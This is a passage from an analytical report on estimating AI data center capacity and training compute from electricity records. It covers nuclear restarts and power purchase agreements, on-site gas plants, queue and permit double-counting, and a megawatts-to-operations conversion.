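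Crane needs both a license and the right to deliver its power to the grid. In June 2026, FERC allowed Constellation to transfer 760 MW of capacity rights on PJM's grid from a plant in Philadelphia (World Nuclear News, *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project*, 2026). A restarting plant can therefore face the generator queue even though its old power lines are still there.

The Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa closed in 2020. In October 2025, Google and the plant's owner, NextEra, announced an agreement for Google to buy power from the restarted plant. An Iowa cooperative plans to buy the rest. In September 2026, the federal government closed a loan of up to $1.9 billion for the restart, which regulators still had to approve (Stan, 2026, *US lends $1.9bn to restart Duane Arnold for Google*). The loan comes to about $3 million per megawatt.

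Palisades is the closest of the nuclear restarts to running. Its previous owner closed it in May 2022. Holtec, a nuclear services company, acquired the plant to dismantle it but soon decided to revive it. The original buyers of the power were Wolverine Power Cooperative and Hoosier Energy, which supply rural and small-town customers. Holtec made its plan before AI had much effect on electricity forecasts, so a restart alone is not evidence of AI demand.

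Holtec has also had trouble keeping to a schedule. It began loading fuel at Palisades at the end of August 2026 but stopped in September after a fuel assembly tilted out of position. Workers retrieved it with a machine that engineers designed and built in two weeks. By November 30 the reactor had all its fuel and was in cold shutdown, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). Holtec still had to test the safety systems, heat and pressurize the reactor, start the chain reaction and connect the generator to the grid. The US energy secretary had expected the plant to be running before 2027, but in late October Holtec declined to give a date, according to EconoTimes' *Holtec Gives No Palisades Restart Date Despite Wright's Forecast*.

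Similar delays at Crane or Duane Arnold would not necessarily slow AI. Microsoft's and Google's data centers draw power from the grid, not directly from these reactors, so they could keep running on power from other plants.

### Purchases from running plants

The largest nuclear contracts mostly cover power that plants were already producing. Some also pay for uprates, which raise a reactor's output through better turbines, pumps or controls, or more highly enriched fuel.

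| Buyer and plants | Total (MW) | New capacity (MW) | Term | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Susquehanna | 1,920 | 0 | Through 2042 | In stages, full amount by 2032 |
| Meta, Clinton | 1,121 | 30 | 20 years | From June 2027 |
| Meta, three Vistra plants | 2,609 | 433 | 20 years | From late 2026, full amount by 2034 |
| Amazon, Calvert Cliffs | 690 | 190 | 20 years | Uprates in 2030–2032 |
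| Google, Constellation plants in PJM | 3,590 | 890 | 20 years for uprates, 15 for the rest | Uprates in 2028–2032 |
| Google, Georgia Power plants | 96 | 96 | Not stated | Not stated |

These contracts total about 10 GW, of which only 1.6 GW is new capacity.

Reports of the same deal can use very different figures. Constellation (2026) advertised Amazon's Calvert Cliffs contract as adding 190 MW, while *Amazon nuclear power deal unlocks $3bn Maryland investment* (Holloway, 2026) reported that Amazon had secured 690 MW, and both figures are correct. Google's October 2026 deal with Constellation made headlines for its 890 MW of uprates, but Google also agreed to buy three times as much from Constellation's existing fleet.

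The larger figure is a better indicator of how much electricity a company expects to use or wants to hedge, while the smaller one is a better indicator of whether the grid will be able to supply additional data centers. If Google buys 2,700 MW that already goes to PJM's customers, PJM has no more power than before, and those customers will need to get the same amount from somewhere else.

Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, argues that data centers should use existing plants because waiting for a new plant for every new megawatt would hold back the industry. Existing plants can serve new customers when there is spare capacity, which most grids have outside peak hours. But a power purchase agreement does not create that capacity, and PJM expects data centers to add about 30 GW to its peak demand by 2030.

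Uprates can fill only a small part of this gap. *US Nuclear Operators Pursue Reactor Uprates as AI Electricity Demand Surges* (2026) puts the remaining potential at 3 to 8 GW nationwide. Hyperscalers have already claimed 1.6 GW of that, between a fifth and just over half.

Clinton's owner had planned to close the plant in 2017 because it was losing money, but Illinois kept it open with a subsidy that runs until mid-2027, according to Enlit World. Meta's contract starts just as the subsidy ends. If the plant would otherwise have closed, Meta is preserving about 1.1 GW that the grid would have lost, even though the plant is not new. Meta's head of global energy, Urvi Parekh, tied the purchase to the company's "AI ambitions."

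The federal government has also offered Vistra a loan of up to $4.2 billion, which would cover 433 MW of uprates and preserve about 4 GW of existing capacity (DiGangi, 2026, *DOE intends to loan Vistra $4.2B for nuclear fleet improvements*). Three weeks later, it offered Constellation up to $5 billion for 1.1 GW of uprates at eight plants (Patel, 2026, *DOE Offers Constellation Up to $5B Loan*). The Google and Amazon contracts account for 1,080 MW of Constellation uprates, so the loan probably covers mostly the same projects, and adding its 1.1 GW to the PPA total would count them twice.

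Outside the United States, Google has agreed to buy up to half the capacity of the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland, which will help the owner, Fortum, keep the plant open until 2050.

### Federal rules on data centers beside power plants

Amazon originally planned to connect data centers on the Susquehanna nuclear plant's side of the meter, so that their power would not cross the grid. In 2024 it bought a data center campus next to the Pennsylvania plant from Talen Energy, the plant's main owner, with plans for up to 960 MW. Such an arrangement could spare a developer years of waiting for new transmission lines.

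Other utilities objected that the campus would still depend on the grid for backup and stability but would pay too little toward its cost. In November 2024, FERC rejected a change to the plant's grid agreement that would have raised the direct supply from 300 MW to 480 MW. In June 2025, Amazon and Talen signed a new contract that doubled the volume to 1,920 MW. The power will reach Amazon's data centers through the grid.

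In December 2025, FERC found PJM's tariff unjust and unreasonable because it lacked clear terms for large customers located at power plants. FERC ordered PJM to offer new transmission services. A customer could reserve a limited amount of power from the grid, or take interruptible service, either permanently or until PJM finishes the necessary upgrades.

A limited reservation makes grid records harder to interpret. Suppose a 1 GW data center gets 800 MW from the reactor next door and reserves the other 200 MW from the grid. An estimate based only on the reservation would understate the site's power demand by 80%. If the reactor had been supplying the grid, PJM would also lose 800 MW of supply while recording only 200 MW of new demand.

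Most of the later nuclear deals avoid this problem by leaving the plant's output on the grid. This makes AI harder to track, because the plant's location is no longer good evidence of where the computers are. Google's purchases from Constellation could match the electricity use of data centers anywhere in PJM's territory.

### Contracts for new reactors

Hyperscalers have also backed four companies that are developing new types of reactors. None of the four has yet run a commercial power plant.

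Google agreed in October 2024 to support up to 500 MW of nuclear capacity from Kairos Power by 2035. The first reactor, a 50 MW plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, is due around 2030 and will sell its output to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility. Google will receive the clean-energy credits for its data centers in the region, but the power will go to the utility's customers generally.

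Amazon invested in X-energy the same month. Their partnership aims for more than 5 GW by 2039, but Amazon has not agreed to buy that much electricity. The first project, in Washington state, would begin with four reactors totaling 320 MW in the early 2030s.

Meta made the largest set of commitments in January 2026, when it also signed with Vistra. It agreed to fund two TerraPower reactors that could supply up to 690 MW as early as 2032. It also acquired rights to about 2.1 GW from up to six more TerraPower reactors by 2035. Its agreement with Oklo supports a 1.2 GW campus in Pike County, Ohio, where the first reactors are due as early as 2030 and the full capacity by 2034.

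Schedules for new reactor designs are unreliable, and some partners may change. In September 2026, the construction company Bechtel withdrew from a TerraPower project, World Nuclear News reported.

These deals are weak evidence about the next frontier training runs, even if every reactor opens on time. The largest AI data centers take years to build, so companies will train their 2027 and 2028 models at sites that are already operating or under construction. By the time a reactor opens in 2032, the company buying its power will probably have replaced most of the chips it is installing now.

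The early cost is also low compared with the size of the announcements. Amazon led a $500 million investment round in X-energy, in return for equity that Amazon could later sell. Data centers using 5 GW would cost about $150 billion, 300 times as much. A hyperscaler only moderately confident about AI in the late 2030s could sensibly spend $500 million to have the option.

### Gigawatts by delivery year

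The table below includes only new supply, because contracts for existing output add no power to the grid. It counts each project at full capacity and uses the owner's schedule.

| Due | New supply (GW) | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.8 | Crane |
| 2029 | 0.6 | Duane Arnold |
| 2028–2032 | 1.1 | Constellation uprates for Google and Amazon |
| By 2034 | 0.4 | Vistra uprates for Meta |
| 2030–2035 | 4.5 | Kairos, Oklo and TerraPower reactors |
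| By 2039 | 5.0 | X-energy reactors |
| No date | 0.1 | Georgia Power and Clinton uprates |
| **Total** | **12.6** | |

The contracts total 21 GW, including existing output from running plants. About three-quarters of the total is from new reactors, and much of that is optional. Three contracts, for Susquehanna, Clinton and the Vistra plants, cover 5.2 GW of existing output. All three will have begun deliveries by the end of 2027, though Susquehanna's may not reach the full amount until 2032.

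Corio expects Google's uprates and restarts to provide nearly 25% of a federal goal of 5 GW by 2030, or about 1.2 GW. Duane Arnold and the Georgia uprates would supply roughly 0.7 GW of this, which leaves about 0.5 GW for the Constellation uprates. Adding Crane brings the estimated new supply for all hyperscalers to around 2 GW by 2030.

Two gigawatts is very little for the industry. In the year to July 2025, US data center capacity grew by that much in less than two months on average. Most AI data centers that open before 2030 will need other sources of power, including on-site gas plants.

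### Why a restart is stronger evidence than a purchase from a running plant

The owner of a running plant has already paid for it and will normally sell its power to someone. If a hyperscaler signs a power purchase agreement with the plant, this mainly changes who bears the price risk at first. The buyer may need the power for new data centers, but it could also be hedging electricity costs at existing ones or meeting a clean-energy target.

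Restarting a nuclear plant takes years of heavy spending before it produces any power. The owner has to rehire and train operators, repair equipment, buy fuel and satisfy the NRC, and it usually wants a buyer before it starts. The buyer typically pays enough to cover the refurbishment. A company that only wanted clean energy could often get it sooner and more cheaply from a wind or solar farm or from a reactor that was already running. When a buyer is willing to wait for a restart, this suggests that it expects to need a lot of steady power in the region for a long time and doubts the market will have enough.

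By the same reasoning, an uprate is better evidence than a purchase of existing output. Constellation plans to spend more than $4.3 billion on Google's 890 MW, or about $4.8 million per megawatt. It would be unlikely to do this without a customer.

Federal support weakens the case for treating restarts as a signal of AI compute demand. *NextEra secures $1.9B DOE loan for Duane Arnold nuclear restart* (Walton, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy has financed all three restarts, so the projects do not depend on the buyers' contracts alone. The government has its own reasons to want more reactors, and its cheap loans allow a project to go ahead with a less committed buyer.

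Cooperatives with no large AI business were willing to sign contracts for power from Palisades, so ordinary utilities might eventually have bought power from Crane and Duane Arnold as demand rose, even if Microsoft and Google had not wanted it. But Constellation closed Crane in 2019 because it was losing money, and announced its return only after securing Microsoft's contract.

The two nuclear restarts backed by hyperscalers are also small, at 1.45 GW combined. Either company could change its plans for a single large campus by more than that.

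### Does a 20-year contract show confidence in AI?

The length of a PPA mainly reflects the seller's need to recover its investment, so a 20-year contract is weak evidence that the buyer expects AI demand to last that long. Clinton's contract, for example, covers roughly the period of the plant's next license, which does not depend on a forecast of AI demand.

The buyer also risks much less than the contract's total value. At 93% output, a 1,000 MW plant produces about 8.1 million megawatt-hours a year. At a hypothetical price of $80 per megawatt-hour, the buyer would pay about $650 million a year, or $13 billion over 20 years. But if its AI business failed, it could resell the electricity. At a market price of $50, it would lose $30 per megawatt-hour, or about $240 million a year. Even if prices stayed that low for all 20 years, the loss would be around $5 billion before discounting, a sixth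 of the typical cost of a 1 GW AI data center.

A PPA may be riskier for the buyer than this suggests, because a collapse in AI demand would probably lower power prices wherever data centers had been driving them up. The buyer would then lose money on its PPA and its data centers at the same time. But the electricity would still have other uses, while AI chips lose much of their value within a few years. A hyperscaler therefore shows far more confidence in AI by ordering $30 billion of buildings and chips than by signing a PPA.

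The same power could also run ordinary cloud services. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computers to businesses for uses such as databases and websites, and their cloud divisions were growing before the AI boom. Meta has a much smaller cloud business, and its energy chief explicitly linked the Clinton purchase to AI, so its contracts are probably better evidence of AI plans than the others'. However, Meta also needs a lot of power for Facebook and Instagram.

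A PPA is more informative when other records link it to a specific data center. Amazon owns a campus beside Susquehanna, and its contract grows in stages until 2032, as one would expect if Amazon were filling that site and others nearby over several years. Google's purchase of 2,700 MW from Constellation's existing plants has no such link. It could supply new AI campuses or fix the price of power for data centers that Google has run for years.

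## On-site generation: AI power that the queues miss

A nuclear contract does not shorten the wait for a grid connection, but a growing number of developers avoid that wait by building power plants next to their data centers. The industry calls this "behind-the-meter" power because it reaches the computers without passing through the utility's meter. In December 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that every major AI cluster except xAI's ran on grid power. By October 2026, developers had announced more than 100 on-site gas plants for US data centers, totaling over 115 GW, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026).

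### Why developers build their own plants

Rabobank's *The sprint* (2026) puts the wait for a grid connection at three to seven years, compared with one to two years to build a data center. Fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it, can be ready in as little as 90 days. Piston engines and small turbines derived from jet engines take one to two years. The large, efficient turbines that utilities prefer take three to seven years, so developers often buy dozens or hundreds of smaller, less efficient machines.

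Many sites also need batteries, because AI training can change a data center's power draw faster than an engine or turbine can follow. At xAI's first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, the draw jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, according to Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*

Local rules can also push developers off the grid. AEP Ohio's minimum charges make a grid connection more expensive, while a 2025 state law created a 45-day approval process for on-site plants. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a report from the energy-data firm Cleanview, found in mid-2026 that Ohio had more on-site data center power under construction than any other state. Some developers that left AEP Ohio's pipeline may therefore have built their own plants instead of canceling their projects or moving to another state.

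### How the plants relate to the grid

A bridge plant powers a data center until its grid connection is ready. Vantage Data Centers has powered a site in Sterling, Virginia, this way since September 2025, after the local utility said a connection would take many years. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) say most on-site plants are meant as bridges. The generators can become backups once the site is connected to the grid.

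Other developers plan to keep the on-site plant as the main source and use the grid as backup. A fully separate data center has no grid connection. Meta's two 200 MW gas plants in New Albany, Ohio, are for this kind of data center.

The arrangement largely determines where the power shows up:

| Arrangement | Interconnection queue | Utility load forecast | PPA count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary bridge | Usually listed as a future customer | Counted from the year grid service starts | Usually absent |
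| On-site plant, grid as backup | Listed at full size or only at its grid limit | May include only the power the grid must supply | Usually absent |
| Fully separate plant | Absent | Absent | Usually absent |

A data-center company that owns its power plant doesn't need a PPA, but if another company owns the plant, the two sign a similar contract. Williams, a gas pipeline company, is building a 350 MW plant for a Meta data center in Bowling Green, Ohio, under a 10-year energy service agreement. A list of clean-energy PPAs would not include this agreement.

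Outsiders can't always tell which arrangement a developer has chosen. The Bowling Green plant will start out separate from the grid, but it is a few hundred feet from a large substation, and Meta has told local officials that it will pay for new transmission lines. Thomas thinks the data center will probably connect eventually.

### How much on-site power there is

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reported in April that at least three of the seven US sites in OpenAI's Stargate program would use on-site gas. The site in Abilene, Texas, combines gas with grid power, while those in Shackelford County, Texas, and Doña Ana County, New Mexico, would rely on their own plants. A fourth site, in Milam County, Texas, will get most of its power from new plants and storage that its developer is building, but Epoch AI could not identify the type of plant. The sites in Wisconsin, Michigan and Ohio use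 or are likely to use the grid. The four sites with on-site power account for more than two-thirds of Stargate's planned capacity, so a tally of grid requests could miss much of the program.

The largest data centers proposed worldwide in the first half of 2026 were still fully off-grid, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026), though combinations of grid and on-site power were becoming more common.

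xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has the most on-site power in operation. Colossus 1 started on mobile turbines and has since connected to the grid. Colossus 2 is in Memphis, but its main power plant is across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. By July 2026, the plant had a capacity of about 1,775 MW and regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines there, according to Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. Because the plant and the computers are in different states, a state-by-state tally of power plants would put this AI capacity in the wrong place.

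National totals vary widely. *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos, 2026) counts 189 GW of planned gas plants that would mainly serve data centers. *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (Day and Chediak, 2026) reports a figure of 126 GW from the research firm BloombergNEF. *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (Axios, 2026) cites a count of 10.6 GW, covering 12 projects where on-site power is the main supply.

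The construction figures are closer together. Martos found 16.9 GW under construction in mid-2026, and Cleanview found 15.8 GW in October, plus 4.9 GW in operation. In June, however, Cleanview had reported only 1.1 GW under construction, or 7.8 GW counting the full planned power of campuses where any building had begun. Thomas (2026), in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, says construction roughly quadrupled between June and October, but 15.8 GW is 14 times the 1.1 GW reported in June. In October, Cleanview changed how it tracks these plants, which probably explains much of the difference.

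A power plant's capacity also overstates the computing it can support, because an isolated site needs spare generators. Rabobank assumes developers install 40% to 65% more capacity than they need. On that basis, the 4.9 GW in operation could serve data centers with 3.0 to 3.5 GW of facility power, or about 2.3 to 2.7 GW of IT power. The IT figure is close to the 3 GW that Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site plants to supply by the end of 2026.

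Forecasters disagree about how much more developers will build. S&P Global expects 22 to 32 GW of on-site generation by 2030, about a quarter of new data center capacity. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site plants to power well over half of new US data centers from 2028.

### How the same power can be missed or counted twice

A data center with no grid connection can use a gigawatt without entering a queue. Queues can also miss almost as much demand from a data center with a limited connection, such as one beside a reactor. ERCOT's Batch Zero lets a site with its own new plant connect more computers than the local lines could support, as long as it never draws more than a set amount from the grid. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give the example of a 1,000 MW data center limited to 100 MW from the grid. ERCOT's yearly allocations would show only the 100 MW.

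Bridge plants make queue records wrong about when a data center starts running. If Vantage's request is still in its utility's pipeline, the records list the data center as waiting for power, even though its computers have been running since 2025.

Adding several records together can cause the opposite error. Suppose a 1,000 MW data center requests a full grid connection and builds a 1,200 MW plant that can sell its surplus. The data center may appear in the customer queue at 1,000 MW, and the plant may appear at 1,200 MW in both the generator queue and a tally of on-site plants. The records add up to 3,400 MW for a site that will never use more than 1,000 MW. This overlap already exists in Texas, where in about 60 days in spring 2026 developers filed 17 requests to connect gas plants. Several were for plants beside large data centers or other large customers, New Project Media reported.

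Adding the grid and permit records is sometimes correct. Crusoe's Goodnight campus in Texas has agreements to connect 525.5 MW and has applied for an air permit for up to 933 MW of gas generation. The total is about 1.46 GW, close to the 1.3 GW of facility power the campus would need for its planned 1 GW of IT power. Counting only one record would miss a large part of the site.

Martos counted 77 GW of planned gas plants for data centers across Texas. The 474 GW queue could leave out all 77 GW, if none of those data centers requested a grid connection, or already include all of it, if they all requested full connections. Adding the plants to the queue could therefore count up to 77 GW twice. Nobody has published a site-by-site match showing how much they overlap.

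### Air permits, equipment orders and gas pipelines

On-site plants leave their own records, including air permits, which often list the model and number of turbines. Developers tend to leave these details out of press releases. Cleanview uses the permits with satellite images to work out what a developer is installing.

Regulators calculate how much pollution a plant would emit if it ran at full power all year. A typical plant with simple gas turbines faces a much slower review if that amount exceeds 250 tons of any pollutant. The developer can avoid the slower review by accepting a limit on emissions. At the New Mexico Stargate site, known as Project Jupiter, one of two proposed plants could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and the developer requested a cap of 248.9 tons. If emissions rise in proportion to output, the plant could have averaged only about 48% of its full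 power under that cap. Adding up the capacity of the turbines in the application would then have greatly overestimated the electricity the plant could supply.

Regulators considered the cap too close to the threshold to enforce. The developer lowered the cap, but after more than 7,000 public comments it withdrew the application and switched to fuel cells. In August 2026, the state's supreme court paused the permit process for the new design.

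A permit is also weak evidence that a plant will be built. Holbrook and colleagues found that a proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant in Texas got its permit in less than four weeks for $900, less than a hundredth of the state's minimum fee for a grid study. The permit did not require a tenant, financing or a gas supply.

Permits can also miss real plants. Mississippi allowed xAI's portable turbines to run for up to a year without air permits. In March 2026, the state approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant, about a third less than the capacity at Southaven in July. Regulators' emails revealed many of the turbines, according to *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company has since agreed to remove all 69 temporary turbines, which it says will take a year, according to *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas* (Campbell,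 2026).

Equipment orders show more commitment because developers usually have to pay deposits. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding orders for on-site AI power, including about 20 GW from the second quarter of 2026. SemiAnalysis sells the detailed data to subscribers, so most readers can't check which projects the count includes. The total is almost three times the roughly 27 GW of permitted or installed equipment that Thomas had traced by June, though newer orders may account for some of the difference.

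Some buyers order turbines without having a data center to put them in, and they can profit because the shortage has created a resale market. In one deal, a buyer paid 16% more than the original price to take over a delivery slot. While such premiums last, a developer that loses its tenant may be able to sell its turbines at a profit, so an order is less of a commitment than its price suggests. Developers also rent machines, which never appear as orders from them. According to Occam Edge's *Dark Gigawatts*, developers do not publicly disclose these rentals, and nobody can verify from public records how much on-site capacity is running.

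A gas contract can show how large a power plant a developer is preparing to run. The Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas has a contract for 150 million cubic feet of gas a day. At about 1,030 British thermal units (Btu) per cubic foot and 8,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour of electricity, that is enough for roughly 750 MW. The campus's pending air permit covers 5,230 MW, about seven times as much. The developer may sign more gas contracts later, or it may have requested a large permit in case it decides to build more.

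Pipeline filings also help show when on-site power can start. Project Jupiter's pipeline was due to enter service on August 15, 2026, but it had no approved route by then. Its builder now plans to put it in service in February 2027, and Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027. A satellite image of the data center alone would not show this delay.

Many on-site proposals are as speculative as requests in a grid queue. In June, 60% of the capacity Cleanview tracked had not received a permit. The developer Fermi America says its Texas campus, planned for up to 17 GW, is under construction. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that months of satellite images showed no noticeable activity there because the company, without a tenant, could not raise the money. Historically, about 30% of proposed US gas plants have begun operating,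 Thomas said in a report quoted by Human Progress. At that rate, the 115 GW of announced plants would yield about 35 GW.

### What the extra cost shows about urgency

Rabobank estimates that on-site gas power costs $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour, compared with $90 to $95 from the grid. A 1 GW data center with an 80% load factor uses about 7 million megawatt-hours a year, so on-site gas would cost its owner between $35 million and $525 million more each year.

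That is small compared with the revenue a data center can earn. Microsoft agreed to pay the cloud company Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW of computing in New Jersey, or $11.6 million per megawatt each year. At that price, a data center with 1 GW of facility power and 770 MW of IT power would earn about $8.9 billion a year. Even the highest premium for on-site power would total $2.6 billion over five years, or about three and a half months of revenue. If the owner kept a third of its revenue after other costs, opening one year earlier would cover the premium.

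Holbrook and colleagues make a much stronger claim, estimating that selling access to AI models can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt, enough to pay for a $5 billion power plant in about 20 days. The estimate is for computers that serve paying users. A company earns nothing directly from those computers while using them to train a new model, and prices could fall as more capacity opens.

Paying the premium therefore shows that a company wants computing soon, but it is weak evidence of how much the company will want in the 2030s. A company that could connect to the local grid within a year would have little reason to pay the premium, so a rise in on-site generation may partly mean that grid connections have become slower. Longer commitments are better evidence of later demand. Meta's 10-year agreement in Bowling Green suggests that it expects to need the plant for more than a short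 wait for a grid connection.

Developers also accept lower reliability in exchange for speed. Axios reported that Stargate's Abilene site had gone offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment. Thomas argues that training can tolerate such outages better than serving users can, because a company can save a training run's progress and resume later. On-site power might therefore be a sign of training, but Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say AI companies now accept more downtime for both uses, and Meta targets only about 99% uptime at many of its AI data centers, which allows more than three and a half days offline a year.

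## From megawatts to training compute

Queues, contracts and air permits measure power, but AI researchers measure a model's scale by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The largest known training run took about 5×10²⁶ operations. Estimating how large a run a data center could support requires converting megawatts into operations, and a power record gives only the first number in that calculation.

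### The conversion

**Total operations = (P ÷ o ÷ w) × f × u × t**

- P is the facility power.
- o is the ratio of facility power to IT power at the site's peak.
- w is the IT power needed for each chip. Dividing P by o and then by w gives the number of chips.
- f is the peak number of operations a chip can do per second.
- u is utilization, the share of that peak the chips achieve in training.
- t is the length of the training run in seconds.

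Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets o by default to 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators, on either side of the typical 1.3. Operators often publish a lower figure because they average it over the year, while cooling systems use the most power on hot days. Google's average was 1.09 in 2025, and using it to convert a site's capacity would overstate the site's IT power.

A data center needs far more power per AI chip than the chip's rating. Nvidia rates the H100, which went on sale in 2022, at 700 W. The rest of the server brings this to about 1,275 W per chip, and networking and other IT equipment bring it to about 1,450 W. The newer B200 is rated at 1,000 W and needs about 1,740 W in all, based on the ratio Epoch AI derived from one of Nvidia's recent servers. Once cooling is added, AI chips account for only about 40% of a data center's power, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

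The value of f depends on the chip and on how precisely it stores numbers. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with less precise 8-bit numbers. Researchers compare chips from different companies in H100-equivalents, and one B200 equals about 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI defines the unit by 8-bit speed, so using that speed for a model trained with 16-bit numbers would double the compute estimate.

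Utilization is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its compute estimates, gives a typical range of 30% to 50% for large runs. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a forecast that Epoch AI prepared for EPRI, gives 30% to 40%. Utilization differs from the share of power capacity that a site uses, since a server can draw about 70% of its rated power while its chips do only 35% of their theoretical maximum operations.

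Many recent training runs have lasted about 100 days. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days, and the longest run that EPRI found among recent large models took 180. Training times for frontier language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, but Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a competitor could start later with better chips and methods and still finish first.

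### A 1.2 GW example

Suppose a developer fills a campus with B200s and uses all of them for one 100-day training run with 16-bit numbers:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 1,200 MW ÷ 1.4 | 857 MW |
| Chips | 857 MW ÷ 1,740 W | About 490,000 B200s |
| H100-equivalents | 490,000 × 2.3 | About 1.1 million, rounded to 1 million |
| Peak speed | 1 million × 10¹⁵ | 10²¹ operations per second |
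| Speed achieved | 10²¹ × 35% | 3.5×10²⁰ operations per second |
| Total | 3.5×10²⁰ × 8.64 million seconds | About 3×10²⁷ operations |

The example closely resembles OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, which Epoch AI estimates had 824 MW of IT power and 1.02 million H100-equivalents in November 2026.

The same calculation gives a reasonable answer for Grok 3, which xAI trained on at least 100,000 H100s, probably for around 120 days. At 35% utilization, that comes to 3.6×10²⁶ operations. EPRI estimates roughly 4×10²⁶ and Epoch AI estimates 4.6×10²⁶. This comparison is only a partial test, because Epoch AI also worked from the hardware and the training time.

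At 3×10²⁷ operations, the training run in the example would be about 140 times as large as GPT-4's and six times as large as Grok 4's, the largest known to Epoch AI. Someone has probably done a larger run since Grok 4 came out in 2025, but developers have disclosed too little about many newer models for a good estimate. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3×10²⁷ operations, a little under half the example. It projects 2×10²⁸ by 2028, and a run that size would take the example campus almost two years.

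These comparisons are approximate. Epoch AI gives its compute estimates a threefold margin of error in either direction, even for the models it is most confident about.

### How wrong an estimate from power alone can be

Someone who knows only that a site has 1.2 GW of facility power must guess the other inputs needed to estimate its training compute. The table varies three assumptions one at a time, then all together.

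| Assumption | Low | High | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 0.6 million | 1.2 million | 1.8 to 3.6×10²⁷ |
| Utilization | 30% | 50% | 2.6 to 4.3×10²⁷ |
| Duration | 90 days | 270 days | 2.7 to 8.2×10²⁷ |
| All three | | | 1.4 to 14×10²⁷ |

The low chip figure is for a high-overhead site full of H100s, and the high figure is for an efficient hyperscaler with chips like those in Abilene.

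The highest total is ten times the lowest, though the three guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the result would typically be within a factor of two of the middle of the range. Duration matters most, and it is hard for outsiders to learn before a model comes out.

Number formats widen the range further. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers. Using them would double every total in the table if utilization stayed the same. Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so some of that increase would be misleading in a comparison with older models.

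The chips are easier to identify because the owner's name is often a good clue. Google mostly uses its own TPUs, and Amazon its own Trainium chips. The type of chip can make a large difference to how much computing capacity a megawatt supports. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which it built for Anthropic, has 26% more IT power than Abilene but 20% less computing capacity. Epoch AI's figures work out to about 790 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power at New Carlisle and 1,240 at Abilene.

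Assuming the wrong chip generation causes a similar error. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster that drew 22 MW. H100s drawing the same total power, at 1,500 W each, would have performed about 4×10²⁵ operations in 95 days. That is about twice Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1×10²⁵ for GPT-4, because OpenAI used an older chip that does less work per watt.

The megawatt figure may also be wrong. Epoch AI expects its estimates of a site's IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. A contract specifies an exact amount of power, but customers often draw only about half of it.

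### Why power understates growth in computing

Each generation of chips does more operations per watt, so computing capacity grows faster than power. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for IT power at a single data center had doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. Its June analysis found that the record for computing capacity had doubled every 7 months.

To compare the two trends, it helps to convert them to yearly growth:

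- Power grows by a factor of 2^(12/10), or about 2.3 a year.
- Computing capacity grows by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3 a year.
- Computing per watt therefore grows by 3.28 ÷ 2.30, or about 43% a year.

Over three years at these rates, the record site's power would grow about 12-fold and its computing capacity about 35-fold. Someone who assumed that capacity grew only as fast as power would underestimate the final capacity by almost two-thirds.

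The 43% is close to the trend in hardware. EPRI reports that energy efficiency has improved by 40% a year across nine widely used AI chips since 2019, and by 26% a year across a broader set of 47 graphics chips from 2010 to 2023. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI calculates most sites' computing capacity from their power and the efficiency of the chips it thinks they contain. The result therefore already reflects the trend in chips.

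The growth rate for computing is also uncertain, because it is based on only ten record-setting observations. When Epoch AI randomly varied its data to test the effect of errors, 90% of the results fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. Computing would have grown no faster than power at the low end of that range, while computing per watt would have more than doubled every year at the high end.

xAI's two Colossus sites allow a more direct check because the company disclosed their chips. In September 2024, Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100s, which would need about 145 MW of IT power. In November 2026, Colossus 2 had 1.48 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 MW. Computing per megawatt rose from about 690 H100-equivalents to 1,180, or about 28% a year. Two sites are too few to establish a trend, but this suggests that the true gain could be below 43%.

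Training compute has grown faster still, about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Longer training runs explain most of the difference. If computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year and runs become 1.4 times as long each year, total operations grow about 4.6-fold a year.

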